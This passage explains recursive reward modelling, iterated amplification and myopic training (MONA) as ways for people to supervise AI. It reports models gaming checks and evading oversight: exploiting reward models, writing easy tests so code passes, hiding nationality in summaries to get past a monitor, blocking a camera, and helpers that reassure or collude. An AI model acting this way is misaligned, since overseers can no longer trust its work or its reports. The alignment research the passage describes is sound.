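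Evans and colleagues therefore suggest keeping the slow system available after training. X would answer the questions it can handle in one call, and the system would split the others and call X again. This could also limit the growth of errors during training, but the system needs a way to identify X's unreliable answers. It could use X's confidence, provided that answers given with 90% confidence, for example, are right about 90% of the time. Evans and colleagues cite tests in which neural networks failed this standard by default, although a simple rescaling of their outputs largely fixed the problem.

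## Recursive reward modelling: learning from an assisted person's judgements

In the 2018 puzzles, X could learn an answer only after the assisted person had worked it out. In recursive reward modelling, a model produces a piece of work, the person judges it with help from models trained earlier, and the model learns from the judgement. The person has less to do, because nobody has to show the model how to do the work.

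Leike and colleagues call the models agents because they include systems that take many actions in a row, such as software that runs a business, as well as systems that answer questions. The agents form a series, A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on, each training on broader and harder tasks than the one before.

### The procedure

A₁ learns by ordinary reward modelling. A person judges its work unaided, so its tasks have to be simple enough for that. From then on, each agent helps to train the next. At step k:

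1. Aₖ attempts its task and produces an outcome, such as a report or a design.
2. Aₖ₋₁ helps the person examine the outcome.
3. The person gives a judgement, such as a score or a preference between two outcomes.
4. A reward model trains on these judgements until it can predict them.
5. Aₖ trains by reinforcement learning to produce outcomes that the reward model scores highly.

All of this happens at once, so the person keeps judging new work as Aₖ improves. Aₖ₋₁ might help by looking up background information, summarising more data than the person could read, interpreting what is happening inside Aₖ's network, or solving a smaller problem that the person has split off from the evaluation.

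*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) expresses the arrangement in two equations. Write sᵢ and aᵢ for the situation and the agent's action at time i, Rᵢ for the reward, Dᵢ for the feedback and Θ for the person's preferences, which nobody can observe directly. Then

Rᵢ = M(sᵢ | D₁, …, Dᵢ₋₁)

Dᵢ = G(s₁, a₁, …, sᵢ, aᵢ; Θ)

M is the reward model, and G is the process that turns behaviour and preferences into feedback. In ordinary reward modelling, G is a person. In the recursive version, G also includes the earlier agents, and the rest stays the same. M receives only the feedback, so it cannot distinguish a judgement that reflects the person's preferences from one that reflects an earlier agent's mistake.

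As k grows, the person does a smaller share of the evaluation. Leike and colleagues compare this to a company in which each manager assesses only their own staff, using information from other teams. The user of such a company would teach employees their jobs, teach managers how to assess them, and give instructions to the chief executive. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike says the aim is for machines to do the cognitive labour of evaluation so that people can concentrate on expressing their preferences.

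### Judging a novel

The main example in the 2018 paper is an agent, here called A₂, whose task is to write a good fantasy novel. A person judging the novel unaided would have to read all of it. Helpers trained at the first step can report on the book instead. One agent could do all the jobs below, or each job could have its own agent. The jobs come from the paper, and the rewards are illustrative.

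| Helper's job | What the person rewards |
|---|---|
| Summarise the plot | A summary that includes every important event and invents none |
| Describe how the characters develop | A description that the text supports |
| Assess the flow of the prose | An assessment that seems right after reading the passages it cites |
| Check spelling and grammar | Real mistakes, with few false alarms |

Each job is simpler than writing a novel, because it concerns one aspect of the book and needs much less text. Leike and colleagues point out that most educated people could do these jobs. Judging the results takes some care, though, because a person who has not read a novel cannot tell whether a summary of it is accurate. That person could train the summariser on short stories, which they can read in full, or check its summaries of single chapters.

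Suppose A₂ writes two drafts. The helpers report that the first has livelier prose, but that a character who dies in chapter 3 returns without explanation in chapter 20. The second is plainer but consistent. The person reads the reports, looks up the two chapters and prefers the second draft. This preference is the label, and the reward model converts many such labels into scores using the same comparison formula as in the backflip experiment.

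The reward model learns to predict the person's verdict from the novel itself. In the Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019), a podcast interview, Leike describes this as distilling the whole tree of helpers and people into one model. A₂ can then write thousands of drafts and receive a score for each, though the helpers and the person have looked at only some.

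Nobody tells A₂ to remove the character from chapter 20, so it has to learn to do so from its scores. This may be slow, because a single score gives little information about any one sentence. Leike and colleagues suggest giving feedback at several levels, with separate judgements of a paragraph's spelling and tone and of the plot as a whole.

The helpers could save a lot of reading. According to *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, OpenAI needed about 50,000 comparisons to train InstructGPT, a language model that follows instructions. If each comparison meant reading two novels, which took 20 hours, 50,000 comparisons would take a million hours. If the helpers' reports cut each comparison to half an hour, the total would be 25,000 hours, or about a year's work for a dozen people.

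### Only the evaluation is split

A₂ writes the whole novel, and the helpers assist only with assessing it. In iterated amplification, H splits the question into smaller ones. If the task were to design a transit system, an agent trained by recursive reward modelling would produce a complete design by whatever method it had learned, and helpers would estimate costs or journey times for the person judging it. The person may also give feedback on the reasoning behind the design, but recursive reward modelling does not require this.

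One reader took recursive reward modelling to mean that an agent asked for 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 would pass 1 + 2 and 3 + 4 to other agents. Leike replied that this sounded like imitating an expert's reasoning, and offered another example, in which A₂ proposes a plan and A₁ names the plan's largest weakness (numbering the agents as the paper does). The person decides whether the weakness is real and how serious it is, then takes this into account when judging the plan. If the verdict is pass or fail, A₂ wins when the plan passes and A₁ wins when it fails.

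Training therefore pushes A₁ to raise the most damaging objection the person will accept, and A₂ to produce plans that survive such objections. But A₁ also wins if it persuades the person to reject a sound plan, so the person still has to check whether the objection is true.

Other evaluations need a list of criteria. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Leike considers an agent that designs computer chips too complicated for even an expert to understand fully. An expert still knows what matters in a chip, such as how many calculations it can do per second and how hot it gets. One helper could estimate the speed and another could write a report on the heat. If the person cannot judge the heat report, they split that evaluation too, and continue until they can judge every remaining task unaided. Training starts with those tasks and works upwards.

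The person also has to combine the results. In slides for a talk, Leike (2019) gives the example of evaluating a research paper by checking whether it is well written, whether it is novel, and whether its experiments and proofs are correct. Three of the answers are "yes" and one is "not applicable", so the paper gets a thumbs-up. Combining the chip reports would be harder, because a faster design may also run hotter, and someone has to decide how much heat the extra speed is worth.

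### Training in sequence or together

The simplest schedule is to finish training each agent before starting the next, which lets people test A₁ before they rely on it. However, a summariser that learned from published stories may do badly on A₂'s novels, which will be close to gibberish at the start of training and may become strange in other ways later. Leike and colleagues think it may make more sense in practice to train all the agents jointly, so that each one learns from the kind of material it will receive. The agents could share parameters, or be copies of one agent that play different roles in a game.

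*Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) describes a method related to the joint version. A single policy learns to split tasks, solve the parts and evaluate the results, and the paper presents evidence that each ability needs its own training signal. To evaluate results, the policy writes rubrics (lists of marking criteria) and learns to improve them by comparison with verified outcomes. This improved the policy's work more than using an outside judge directly. Unlike recursive reward modelling, the method splits the task itself. It also needs outcomes that somebody can verify, which are hard to get for a novel or a transit system.

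Joint training makes it harder to keep track of which agent depends on which. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike returns to the helper that looks for bugs in a code base. To prove that a bug exists, the helper might have to write a complicated test, and the person might need another helper to check it. He wants to arrange these dependencies so that they never form a circle. If two agents relied on each other's approval, they could approve each other's mistakes.

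Even if the process isn't circular, the person has to know which tasks to trust a helper with. Leike sorts tasks into levels. People can judge level-one tasks unaided, level-two tasks with a level-one helper, and so on. But an agent may understand the levels better than its supervisors do. During level-three training, it could recognise a level-four task, whose answer nobody can judge properly yet, and do whatever it chose. Leike did not know how to prevent this.

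### Two assumptions

The proposal assumes that a model can learn the user's intentions accurately enough and that, for many tasks, judging the work is easier than doing it. Leike and colleagues say that the proposal is not guaranteed to succeed.

The case for learning intentions is that most people can learn what others want, and that machine learning works well on fuzzy concepts when it has enough examples. Nobody can write down a precise rule for telling cats from dogs, but a network can learn the difference from labelled photographs. Leike and colleagues also argue that a suitable reward function exists. If at least one course of action avoids the harms the user cares about, then a function that rewards the agent only for such courses of action would lead an ideal agent to behave well.

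This argument is sound but establishes very little, because a suitable function may exist even if no feasible number of judgements would be enough to learn it. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that present methods do poorly on cases unlike their training data and that small, deliberate changes to an input can make them fail, but they regard these as practical problems that do not contradict the assumption.

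Some intentions may be hard to learn because people cannot supply good judgements about them. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Leike gave the example of a book of moral philosophy. A person could judge whether the book is new, interesting and intuitively plausible. But real progress in moral philosophy might require readers to change their values, and Leike did not know how anyone would judge whether the change was in the right direction.

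The claim that judging is easier than doing has exceptions beyond the yes-or-no questions and deceptive work described earlier. One example in Leike's essay is that it is easier to write your own signature than to tell whether a squiggle is your signature. Encrypting a picture of a dog is easy, but telling whether encrypted data contains one is very hard. Ordinary products also vary in how easy they are to judge. Most people can compare two smartphones but would need a laboratory to find out whether a nutritional supplement contains what the label claims.

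Helpers might solve this problem for supplements, since an agent could run the laboratory tests. They could do much less about the gene released into an ecosystem. Judging the gene's effects may well be easier than designing it, but the evaluation might not split into any parts that a person can judge before the effects appear. Recursive reward modelling needs such parts, even when the evaluation as a whole is easier than the task.

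Leike does not expect the method to scale indefinitely, but it could still be useful if it worked only up to a point. By 2022 his goal was for it to scale far enough that people could supervise AI systems doing research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend.

### Aspects that nobody evaluates

Suppose the person who judges chip designs asks about speed and heat but forgets about lifespan. One design lasts ten years, and another is 10% faster but fails after one year. If both run equally cool, the person will prefer the faster design, and the agent will learn to produce more like it. Because lifespan isn't part of the evaluation, the agent can sacrifice it to improve anything that is.

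Leike and colleagues therefore require the evaluation to be exhaustive, meaning that its parts must together cover every important aspect of the outcome. They suggest that agents could help here too, with A₂ proposing a way to split the evaluation and A₁ pointing out what the proposal missed. Alternatively, feedback on a proposal could come from real-world results.

Both suggestions have limits. A critic can show that a list is incomplete by naming a missing item, but the list may still be incomplete if the critic finds nothing. Real results would eventually show that the chip was short-lived, but only after it had failed. For outcomes with slower effects, relying on real results means the same long wait that made the transit system hard to judge.

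An open-ended question may do better than a fixed list. In the example where A₁ is asked for the plan's largest weakness, nobody tells it which aspects to consider, so it could point out a problem with a chip's lifespan even if the person had never thought about lifespan. This works only if A₁ is capable enough to spot the problem and the person accepts that it matters.

In the interview, Leike expected human experts to write by hand how to split the evaluation at first. He guessed that this would work on many tasks for three to five levels of recursion, after which the tasks would be too far beyond people for them to say how to split the evaluation. He thought agents that propose the splits were very far off.

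### Mistakes that grow

Leike and colleagues argue that the whole series of agents might be aligned. Their argument follows the pattern of mathematical induction, which proves a statement for every natural number by proving it for 1 and then showing that, if it holds for any number, it holds for the next. A₁ is the starting case, because a person can judge its work unaided. If Aₖ₋₁ is aligned, it helps the person judge Aₖ well, and training on good judgements makes Aₖ aligned too.

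The paper states two conditions for its argument. Reward modelling has to produce aligned agents when the judgements are good, and errors must not build up without limit. The first condition can fail even with a perfect reward model, because the agent might explore too little during training or later face situations it has never met. The second matters because an agent can be slightly misaligned, and small losses of alignment at every step could add up.

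A simple model shows what is at stake. Let eₖ be the share of judgements that are wrong at step k. Suppose that each step introduces new errors at a rate d, and that each percentage point of error in the previous step adds c percentage points to this one. Then

eₖ = d + c × eₖ₋₁

With d and e₁ both at 1%, the results depend almost entirely on c:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
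| c = 0.5 | 1.0% | 1.5% | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| c = 2 | 1% | 3% | 7% | 15% | 31% |

If c is below 1, the error rate never exceeds d/(1 − c), which is 2% in the upper row. For example, c would be 0.5 if the person caught half of the helpers' mistakes before they did damage, and could be 2 if every mistaken report spoiled two judgements. Leike and colleagues hope to make the process self-correcting, which amounts to keeping c low. They suggest using several agents for the same job, or training agents to look for mistakes and counteract them. However, agents with the same training may make the same mistake, as copies of X may.

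Nobody knew the real value of c at the time. In late 2019, Leike told the Future of Life Institute that his team had done little work on how errors accumulate and that the recursive part of the method was still only an idea. It was hard to test because a suitable task had to be too difficult for people to judge unaided but easy enough for existing AI systems.

He suggested that researchers could create such a task by pretending that chess had no program to decide who had won. An amateur would judge whether a position was checkmate, and a helper would colour the squares under threat. This could show how well an agent learns from occasional wrong labels, but Leike thought there were easier ways to study that. Researchers have since run experiments with assisted judges on other tasks.

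### Agents that exploit the reward model

The calculation above assumes that mistakes occur at random and at a fixed rate. But reinforcement learning steers Aₖ towards them, because Aₖ also earns a high reward for bad work that the reward model overrates.

Leike describes an example from the Atari game *Hero*, in which the player earns points by shooting spiders. An agent learned to stand close to a spider, start shooting and then turn away so that the shot missed. The reward model predicted that the shot was about to hit and gave a reward. The spider survived, so the agent could repeat this indefinitely.

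Leike and colleagues reproduce a result from earlier Atari experiments that shows the same effect over a whole training run. Researchers stopped updating a fully trained reward model and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The agent's score according to the reward model rose while its real score in the game fell sharply.

This can happen even when predicted rewards match real ones well. In a comparison across nine Atari games, the learned reward followed the real score well in *Hero*, the game with the spider trick, and poorly in *Breakout* and *Montezuma's Revenge*. A reward model can be accurate in the situations an agent usually reaches and badly wrong in a few that it reaches only by searching for them.

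The main remedy, which worked for Pong, is to keep collecting judgements during training. Someone who watches the agent in *Hero* can see that the spider is still alive and mark the behaviour down. Leike and colleagues also propose that agents could search for weaknesses in the reward model, and a person could review what they found and add it to the training data. The reward model could also estimate its uncertainty, so that the agent asks the person or acts cautiously in unfamiliar situations. They report that such estimates were not yet reliable enough for cases far from the training data.

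An agent might also interfere with the reward, for example by altering the feedback or the computer memory that holds its score. A more accurate reward model would not prevent this. Leike and colleagues recommend secure software and agents that judge possible futures by their current reward model, since these agents would gain nothing by planning to change that model.

They are less confident about errors in the reward model, which they call possibly the greatest weakness of the approach. The recursive version makes the main remedy harder to apply. Anyone can see that a spider is alive, but a person who judges a novel or a code base depends on helpers to notice what is wrong. If A₂ writes code with a kind of bug that A₁ always misses, the person will keep approving the code, and every judgement will teach the reward model that the code is good.

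## Copying answers or maximising ratings: where the training procedures part

A policy trained on a reward model's scores exploits the model's errors because training rewards whatever scores well. In the version of iterated amplification that Christiano and colleagues ran in 2018, the model X had no score to exploit because it only learned to copy the assisted person's answers. Copying also prevents X from learning from answers that the person would recognise as better but would never write.

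### One report, two procedures

In the transit system example, suppose the city wants a report that recommends one of the two designs. The appendix to the 2018 amplification paper shows how H might split this task. The question of cost breaks down into questions about construction, maintenance and disruption, and about how to weigh costs now against costs later. That last question depends on interest rates, what else the city could do with the money and how much people care about the future. H writes the report using the answers from copies of X, and X is trained to produce the same report directly from the two designs.

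In recursive reward modelling, Aₖ writes the report, and the person rates it with help from Aₖ₋₁, which might look up what similar projects cost or recalculate the waiting times. Aₖ must also give its reasons, because with only a verdict, the person would have to do the whole comparison themselves.

A helper may do the same job in both procedures, such as estimating construction costs. In iterated amplification, H uses the estimate to write a report, whereas in recursive reward modelling, the person uses it to check a figure in the agent's report.

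| | HCH | Iterated amplification by copying | Recursive reward modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is split | The question | The question | The evaluation of the report |
| What the person supplies | Subquestions and an answer | Subquestions and a report to copy | A rating, or a choice between two reports |
| What the model is optimised for | There is no model | Matching the assisted person's report | A high score from the reward model |
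| What remains after training | There is no training | X, which writes a report in one go | The agent, its helpers and the reward model |

Christiano and colleagues point out that with an outside measure of quality, the AI system would not need to rely on how the person, H, splits the question, because it could search for whatever method predicted best. Without such a measure, the model, X, has to learn what a good report is from H's answers.

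Recursive reward modelling keeps the standard for judging the agent in a separate reward model. Leike and colleagues see two advantages in this. Developers who understand the reward model know what the agent is optimising for. Developers can also replace the agent with a more capable one without starting again.

### Three objectives

Christiano and colleagues expected many applications to use a learned reward instead of copying, so it helps to compare three variants.

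In imitative amplification, the model learns to copy. Write Xₙ for the current model and Xₙ₊₁ for the one in training. For each question Q, Amplify(Xₙ) produces an answer A, and training adjusts Xₙ₊₁ to maximise the average of

log P(A | Q)

where P(A | Q) is the probability that Xₙ₊₁ gives to A.

In approval-based amplification, Xₙ₊₁ produces the answer and Amplify(Xₙ) rates it. Write V(Q, A) for the rating. Training adjusts Xₙ₊₁ to maximise the average of

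V(Q, A)

In recursive reward modelling, the agent may take many actions before it finishes. The reward model gives a score rᵢ to step i, and training maximises the average of

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

Under the first objective, the assisted person produces the answer, and training can only move the model closer to what that person wrote. Under the other two, the model produces the answer, so training can push it towards anything that scores well, including answers that no person would think of.

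The second and third objectives differ in how far into the future they count rewards. If the agent writes its report in one go and receives one score, the sum has a single term and the two objectives are almost the same. Using a learned reward does not distinguish them, since approval-based amplification could also use a reward model to predict ratings.

### A persuasive bad answer

An invented example shows how copying and maximising can give different results. The assisted person answers a question about the two designs. Nine times out of ten they write A, a competent report. Otherwise they have a good idea and write B. A third report, C, is polished but wrong. The person would never write C, but would overrate it if they read it.

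| Report | How often the person writes it | True worth | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 5 | 5 |
| B | 10% | 8 | 8 |
| C | Never | 1 | 9 |

A model that copies perfectly writes A and B as often as the person does, so its reports are worth 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 8 = 5.3 on average. Moving 1% of its probability to C would raise its average penalty from 0.325 to 0.335, so training gives no incentive to write C.

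A model that maximises ratings always writes C, which is worth 1. If something rules C out, it always writes B, which is worth 8. Training a model to maximise ratings can therefore give much worse or much better results than training it to copy, depending on whether a persuasive bad answer exists and whether the model finds it.

Suppose the model finds an answer like C for a share p of all questions and writes B for the rest. Its average is then 8 − 7p, which beats copying as long as p is below about 39%. The threshold is this high because C is merely poor. If C were harmful, with a value of −100, the average would be 8 − 108p, and maximising would beat copying only if p were below 2.5%.

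Recursive reward modelling relies on the helpers to change the ratings. If they point out enough faults in C to lower its rating from 9 to below 8, the model will prefer B, so the rating does not have to fall all the way to 1. But the model searches across all possible reports, so the helpers have to lower the rating enough for every report that the person would otherwise overrate.

### What repeated training tends towards

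The limit of training by perfect copying is HCH. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, notes that reaching it would take unlimited data covering every possible question, an infinitely large model and endless training. He sees an advantage in HCH containing only people, because developers can choose and instruct them, and can hope that all the deliberate pursuit of goals in the tree comes from them.

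Approval-based amplification generally has a different limit, a tree in which people and models alternate. At the top is a model that maximises the rating a person gives its output. That person consults an earlier model, which maximises the rating given by another person, who consults a still earlier model, and so on. To predict what the tree would do, we have to know what each model would write to get the highest rating from the person who rates it.

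The limit of recursive reward modelling is a similar tree, except that each link between a person and a model represents a complete round of reward modelling. Hubinger draws this tree for the case where all the agents are versions of one model at different times. He finds both trees hard to assess, because nobody knows what perfect reward modelling would produce, and it might produce deceptive models.

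In the example, the model at the top writes report C, and the person asks an earlier model whether C has any faults. That model also learned to maximise a rating. If a confident reassurance rated better than an awkward objection, the model would reassure the person, and C would keep its rating of 9.

Hubinger describes one exception. If the person works out their own answer before seeing the model's, and the rating measures only how close the two are, maximising the rating can lead back to HCH. In the example, a report scores 1 if it matches the person's and 0 if it does not. A then scores 0.9 on average, B scores 0.1 and C scores 0, so the model always writes A, and both B and C lose their advantage. The rating also has to keep measuring only closeness. If the person compares the reports themselves, they have to read C, which may change their mind about what counts as a close match.

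The trees with models in them may be more capable than HCH, since they can contain ideas no person would have had. Hubinger warns that maximising ratings will look better than it is if an idea is convincing but useless and takes years to fail, as a transit system might. Everyone can see the problem when such an idea fails quickly. In recursive reward modelling, models that each value the final result differently might also compete for control of the tree.

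### The case against copying

Leike and colleagues doubt that imitation can compete in the long run. Even a model that imitates perfectly performs only as well as the expert it copies. Demonstrations have to come from experts, whereas people with less expertise can often give feedback. Much of an expert's thinking also isn't visible in their actions. For example, an insight may come from an analogy with a problem in another field, and a model trained only on the resulting actions may be unable to reproduce it.

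Iterated amplification addresses part of this. The model copies an assisted person, who gets better as the helpers improve, and the transcripts record some of the thinking between question and answer. Leike and colleagues also allow that imitation may be a useful stepping stone, since agents trained this way could assist with alignment research.

Christiano's *Against mimicry* considers a model that cannot copy its target well, so the result depends on how the model approximates that target. Suppose a small model is trained to reproduce the assisted person's 2,000-word report but cannot. The training penalty is summed over all the words, so the model may reduce it more by matching the tone and layout than by getting right the one cost figure on which the choice between designs depends. A poor imitation of a good report could be worse than a simple report within the model's abilities.

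The obvious remedy for the problems with direct imitation is to train the model to maximise something instead. Christiano suggested that the model could either infer what the person is trying to achieve and pursue that, or maximise a rater's score for how well its actions reproduce the intended behaviour. He called this response sensible, and the only one that researchers really understood. He still thought it worth trying to fix direct imitation, because maximisation has its own problems.

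His second suggestion shows that an imitator can learn by maximising a score. *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes an earlier algorithm of this kind. A classifier, Eva, learns to distinguish the behaviour of a human expert, Hugh, from every strategy that a learner, Arthur, has found so far. Arthur then searches for a strategy that Eva will classify as Hugh's, and the two steps repeat. Arthur uses reinforcement learning, but he is scored on how well he resembles Hugh, not on whether he pleases him.

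Perfect copying may not be safe either. *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* argues that human decisions come from something like planning, so a model that imitates them well will probably contain a planning process too, which might pursue aims nobody chose. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, examine six arguments that an advanced imitator of humans could threaten humanity with extinction, and explain why they think each is wrong. They consider the imitation of humans, whereas in imitative amplification the model imitates a person working with copies of the model, so their conclusion applies only if those copies are also safe.

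### Copying someone who searches

Copying excludes C only if the assisted person would never write it. William_S's *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework* (2019) questions that condition. It claims that, with unlimited computation, copying and reinforcement learning would handle a task in much the same way.

He compared two ways of updating a model, both of which use the assisted person's ratings:

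1. In the version he called imitation, the model suggests an answer. The procedure then draws other possible answers at random, has the assisted person rate each one and keeps the best. The model trains to give that answer.
2. In the reinforcement learning version, the model gives an answer, the assisted person rates it, and training makes the answer more likely in proportion to its rating.

With unlimited computation and perfect training, both versions end with the highest-rated answer, which in the example is C.

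Two commenters, Wei Dai and Rohin Shah, replied that the first version isn't imitation. Wei Dai pointed out that an assisted person might cautiously search only a few possibilities, and that a model trained to imitate them should reproduce that limited search. Shah said that both versions were forms of reinforcement learning. Imitation would involve asking the assisted person many questions and training the model on the resulting question-answer pairs.

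The commenters are right about the definition, and the three objectives above follow their usage. But William_S's reply does not depend on it. The person being copied is free to search through possible answers for the one their helpers rate highest, and a model that copies this person faithfully will write C. Developers could tell the person to search only a little, but William_S thought it might be hard to do this while keeping the system capable, and nobody had worked out what a safe limited search would be.

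Imitative amplification is safer than methods that maximise ratings to the extent that the person being imitated solves problems by splitting them up and reasoning about the parts. If hard problems require the person to search for whatever answer looks best, the demonstrations will have the same problem as maximising ratings, because they too will favour answers that look good whether or not they are.

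Wei Dai also asked what would stop a long training run from finding an answer that fools the assisted person. William_S agreed that this could happen in both versions. He hoped that the assisted person could spend more effort on each new answer as the search went on, or could reject anything doubtful, even if that meant losing some good answers. He presented both as ideas that researchers had yet to work out.

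William_S thought developers could use both methods. A system might learn faster by copying good human examples, and the results should be less surprising. Maximising ratings might work better when the examples are poor or hard to reproduce. A single system could learn to choose an action by maximising a rating, and learn to produce the rating by copying an assisted person. It might even learn to split problems better than its demonstrators, though he added that its behaviour could then end up far from anything they had shown it.

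### Who works out which step helped

In the same discussion, Shah also asked about credit assignment, the problem of working out which of many earlier actions led to a good result. Reinforcement learning usually has to solve this problem, but Shah did not see where it would arise if the assisted person rates each answer by itself.

Christiano replied that a language model still produces its answer one word at a time. Shah explained that this could mean treating each word as an action, with only the last word earning a reward, which is the rating for the whole answer. The algorithm then has to assign credit among the words, even though the person sees only one step. Christiano also mentioned the case of a person evaluating answers by interacting with an assistant over several exchanges, which would be general reinforcement learning.

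The designer therefore decides what counts as one step, and the choice matters when an agent works in stages. Suppose an agent first writes a checklist for judging transit reports and then writes a report, which the person marks against the checklist. The scores here are invented.

| First step | Score for the checklist | Score for the report | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough checklist | 6 | 5 | 11 |
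| Short, easy checklist | 4 | 9 | 13 |

If training adds up the rewards from all the steps, it favours an easy checklist, because that makes a high second score easy to get. Myopic training rewards each step separately, so it favours a thorough checklist. The agent might know that an easy checklist would help it later, but its training doesn't reward it for acting on this.

The same ratings could apply to a worthwhile sacrifice. Suppose the step that earns 4 is a dull survey of passengers instead of the easy checklist, and the survey makes a much better report possible. Myopic training will not teach the agent to do the survey unless the person sees its value in advance and rates it above 6.

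According to Leike and colleagues, reward modelling leaves credit assignment to the agent, so the person has to judge only outcomes. Myopic training leaves it to the person, who must also look out for bad long-term consequences. Leike and colleagues think this limits the agent's ingenuity, though it may also avoid some unsafe behaviour that brings reward only after several steps. As in the backflip experiment, the person still doesn't need to be able to do the task.

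Hubinger argues that the way a model is rewarded also affects what an overseer has to verify. If each answer earns a single rating, the overseer can try to verify that the model cares only about the present answer, which would rule out deception for the sake of later gains. If rewards add up over a whole task, the overseer has to verify that the model ignores everything beyond that task, which may be a less natural way for a model to behave. Even an imitator that looked ahead might give simpler, less useful answers to make the person consulting it easier to predict.

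Giving feedback on reasoning does not by itself remove the choice between copying answers and maximising ratings. Leike and colleagues say that training a model to imitate expert reasoning aims for more interpretable and trustworthy agents than recursive reward modelling does, though it may not be economically competitive. But if the final result also earns a reward, and training passes that reward back to earlier steps, the agent learns reasoning that both looks good and leads to a high final score. Google DeepMind tested what happens when training does not pass the reward back.

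### Short-sighted training with far-sighted ratings

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. The agent trains to maximise only

reward for this step + approval for this step

where the approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the step improves later prospects. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what actually happens later. In the passenger example, they could give the survey extra points because they expect it to be useful.

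The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. Both methods trained on the same scores, but only ordinary reinforcement learning let later scores influence earlier steps.

In the first setting, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a Python programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model checked that each test was valid and correct, but not that the tests covered the problem. One of the programming problems was to decide whether a triangle has two equal sides. If every test used a triangle that does, a program that always returned "true" would pass them all.

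Ordinary training taught the model to write easy tests like these. Over ten runs of each method, the ordinarily trained model earned higher scores than the model trained with MONA, but its programs did worse on a separate set of good tests. The score for passing tests counted ten times as much as the score for writing them, so a model that looked ahead had much to gain from writing easy ones.

In the second setting, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then used the rewritten text to decide whether to approve the loan. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, but cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

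After ordinary training, the model passed on the nationality through its tone. One applicant was a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, and the summary praised her "very low debt-to-income ratio". When only "Welsh" was changed to "English", the summary warned that she had very little disposable income. Models trained with either method almost never triggered the monitor, with average penalties below 0.002 out of 1. Swapping nationalities made the ordinary model's decisions much less accurate but did not affect MONA's. MONA scored about as well as a model can without using nationality. These results come from five runs of each method.

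The monitor may have mattered less than it seems. In one experiment the team accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but the model still hid it. They suspect the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training. The result shows that ordinary training can produce hidden messages between steps, but it is weaker evidence that the monitor caused the model to hide them.

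The third setting was a simple grid on which an agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 per move. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. Agents trained to look further ahead learned to do this, while the fully myopic agent did not. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent had to look further ahead to do the task well. Even with large errors, they could find a level of foresight at which it did the task without blocking the camera.

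All three settings were small, and the researchers designed each to contain an exploit. To leave room for improvement, they also told the programming model that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions. Another setting, in which two agents bid in auctions, was inconclusive because ordinary training never settled on the collusion that MONA was supposed to prevent.

MONA also does not prevent exploits that need only one step. After writing its tests, the model could still write a program that lists the expected outputs. Report C is another example, since it earns its high rating in one step. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such exploits are often easier to detect if designers keep each step small enough to evaluate.

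Myopic training can also provably go beyond imitation. If the approval for an action equals the total reward an expert would go on to earn from the resulting situation, a policy that maximises reward plus approval does at least as well as the expert from every starting point. It can improve on the expert one step at a time, whereas a perfect imitator only matches them.

MONA is limited by what the overseer can foresee. In a match against the champion Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that top players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would not have approved the move in advance, so an agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn it. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend the method for current systems, because they think the risks of ordinary training are still limited enough for monitoring to handle.

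A variant of the loan task showed that the approval must not depend on real outcomes. In this variant, a frozen copy of the model finished each case, and the result served as the approval. The exploit came back because the tone of the summaries again signalled the nationality, and the frozen model responded to it.

Helping the overseer can cause the same problem. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an overseer who asks a prediction market how well a loan summary will score. Traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score, and the overseer would approve the summary without knowing why. The helpers in recursive reward modelling could similarly mislead a person if they reported how well a piece of work would do but left out a reason the person would have objected to.

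## Whether the three are versions of one scheme

Iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling both use a model to help a person, then use what the person does to train a better model. Whether that makes them one scheme depends on what "one scheme" means. It could mean that they use the same training loop with different parts, that they both approximate the same ideal, HCH, or that all three can in theory solve the same problems, even if by different methods.

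### A loop with two parts

In a 2018 online discussion of the recursive reward modelling paper, Christiano described iterated amplification as a very general framework for algorithms with two parts. An amplification procedure makes an agent more capable. A distillation procedure uses a strong expert to train an efficient agent. The output of each goes into the other:

Xₙ₊₁ = Distil(Amplify(Xₙ))

This wide sense of the term doesn't specify how amplification or distillation should work. Christiano said that the main candidates for amplification split a task and call the agent on each piece, but that there are many ways to do so. Distillation could mean copying answers or maximising ratings. The wide sense doesn't require a human either, since Christiano thought the process might start from a simple core of reasoning instead.

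Christiano's hope that the result would be aligned depends on three conditions:

1. Amplification preserves alignment, or a similar property such as corrigibility (roughly, a willingness to accept correction and help with it).
2. Distillation preserves alignment, as long as the expert is smart enough compared with the agent in training.
3. Amplification produces experts that are smart enough.

If the process starts with an aligned agent and the conditions hold in every round, all later agents are aligned too. In the transit system example, suppose copies of X give honest estimates of cost and delay. The conditions then require that a person relying on those estimates makes an honest recommendation, that a model trained on such recommendations is also honest, and that the person and the copies together understand transit well enough to supervise that model.

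Christiano liked this structure because it breaks the problem of training an aligned system into two problems that both look easier, though he expected at least one to contain almost all the difficulty. The main source of difficulty seems to differ between the two training procedures. When X copies the assisted person, many of the doubts, such as the risk of shared false beliefs, concern amplification. When an agent maximises a learned reward, distillation is at least as worrying, because the agent may exploit the reward model. Both procedures have to meet the same conditions, but evidence that one meets them may not be evidence about the other.

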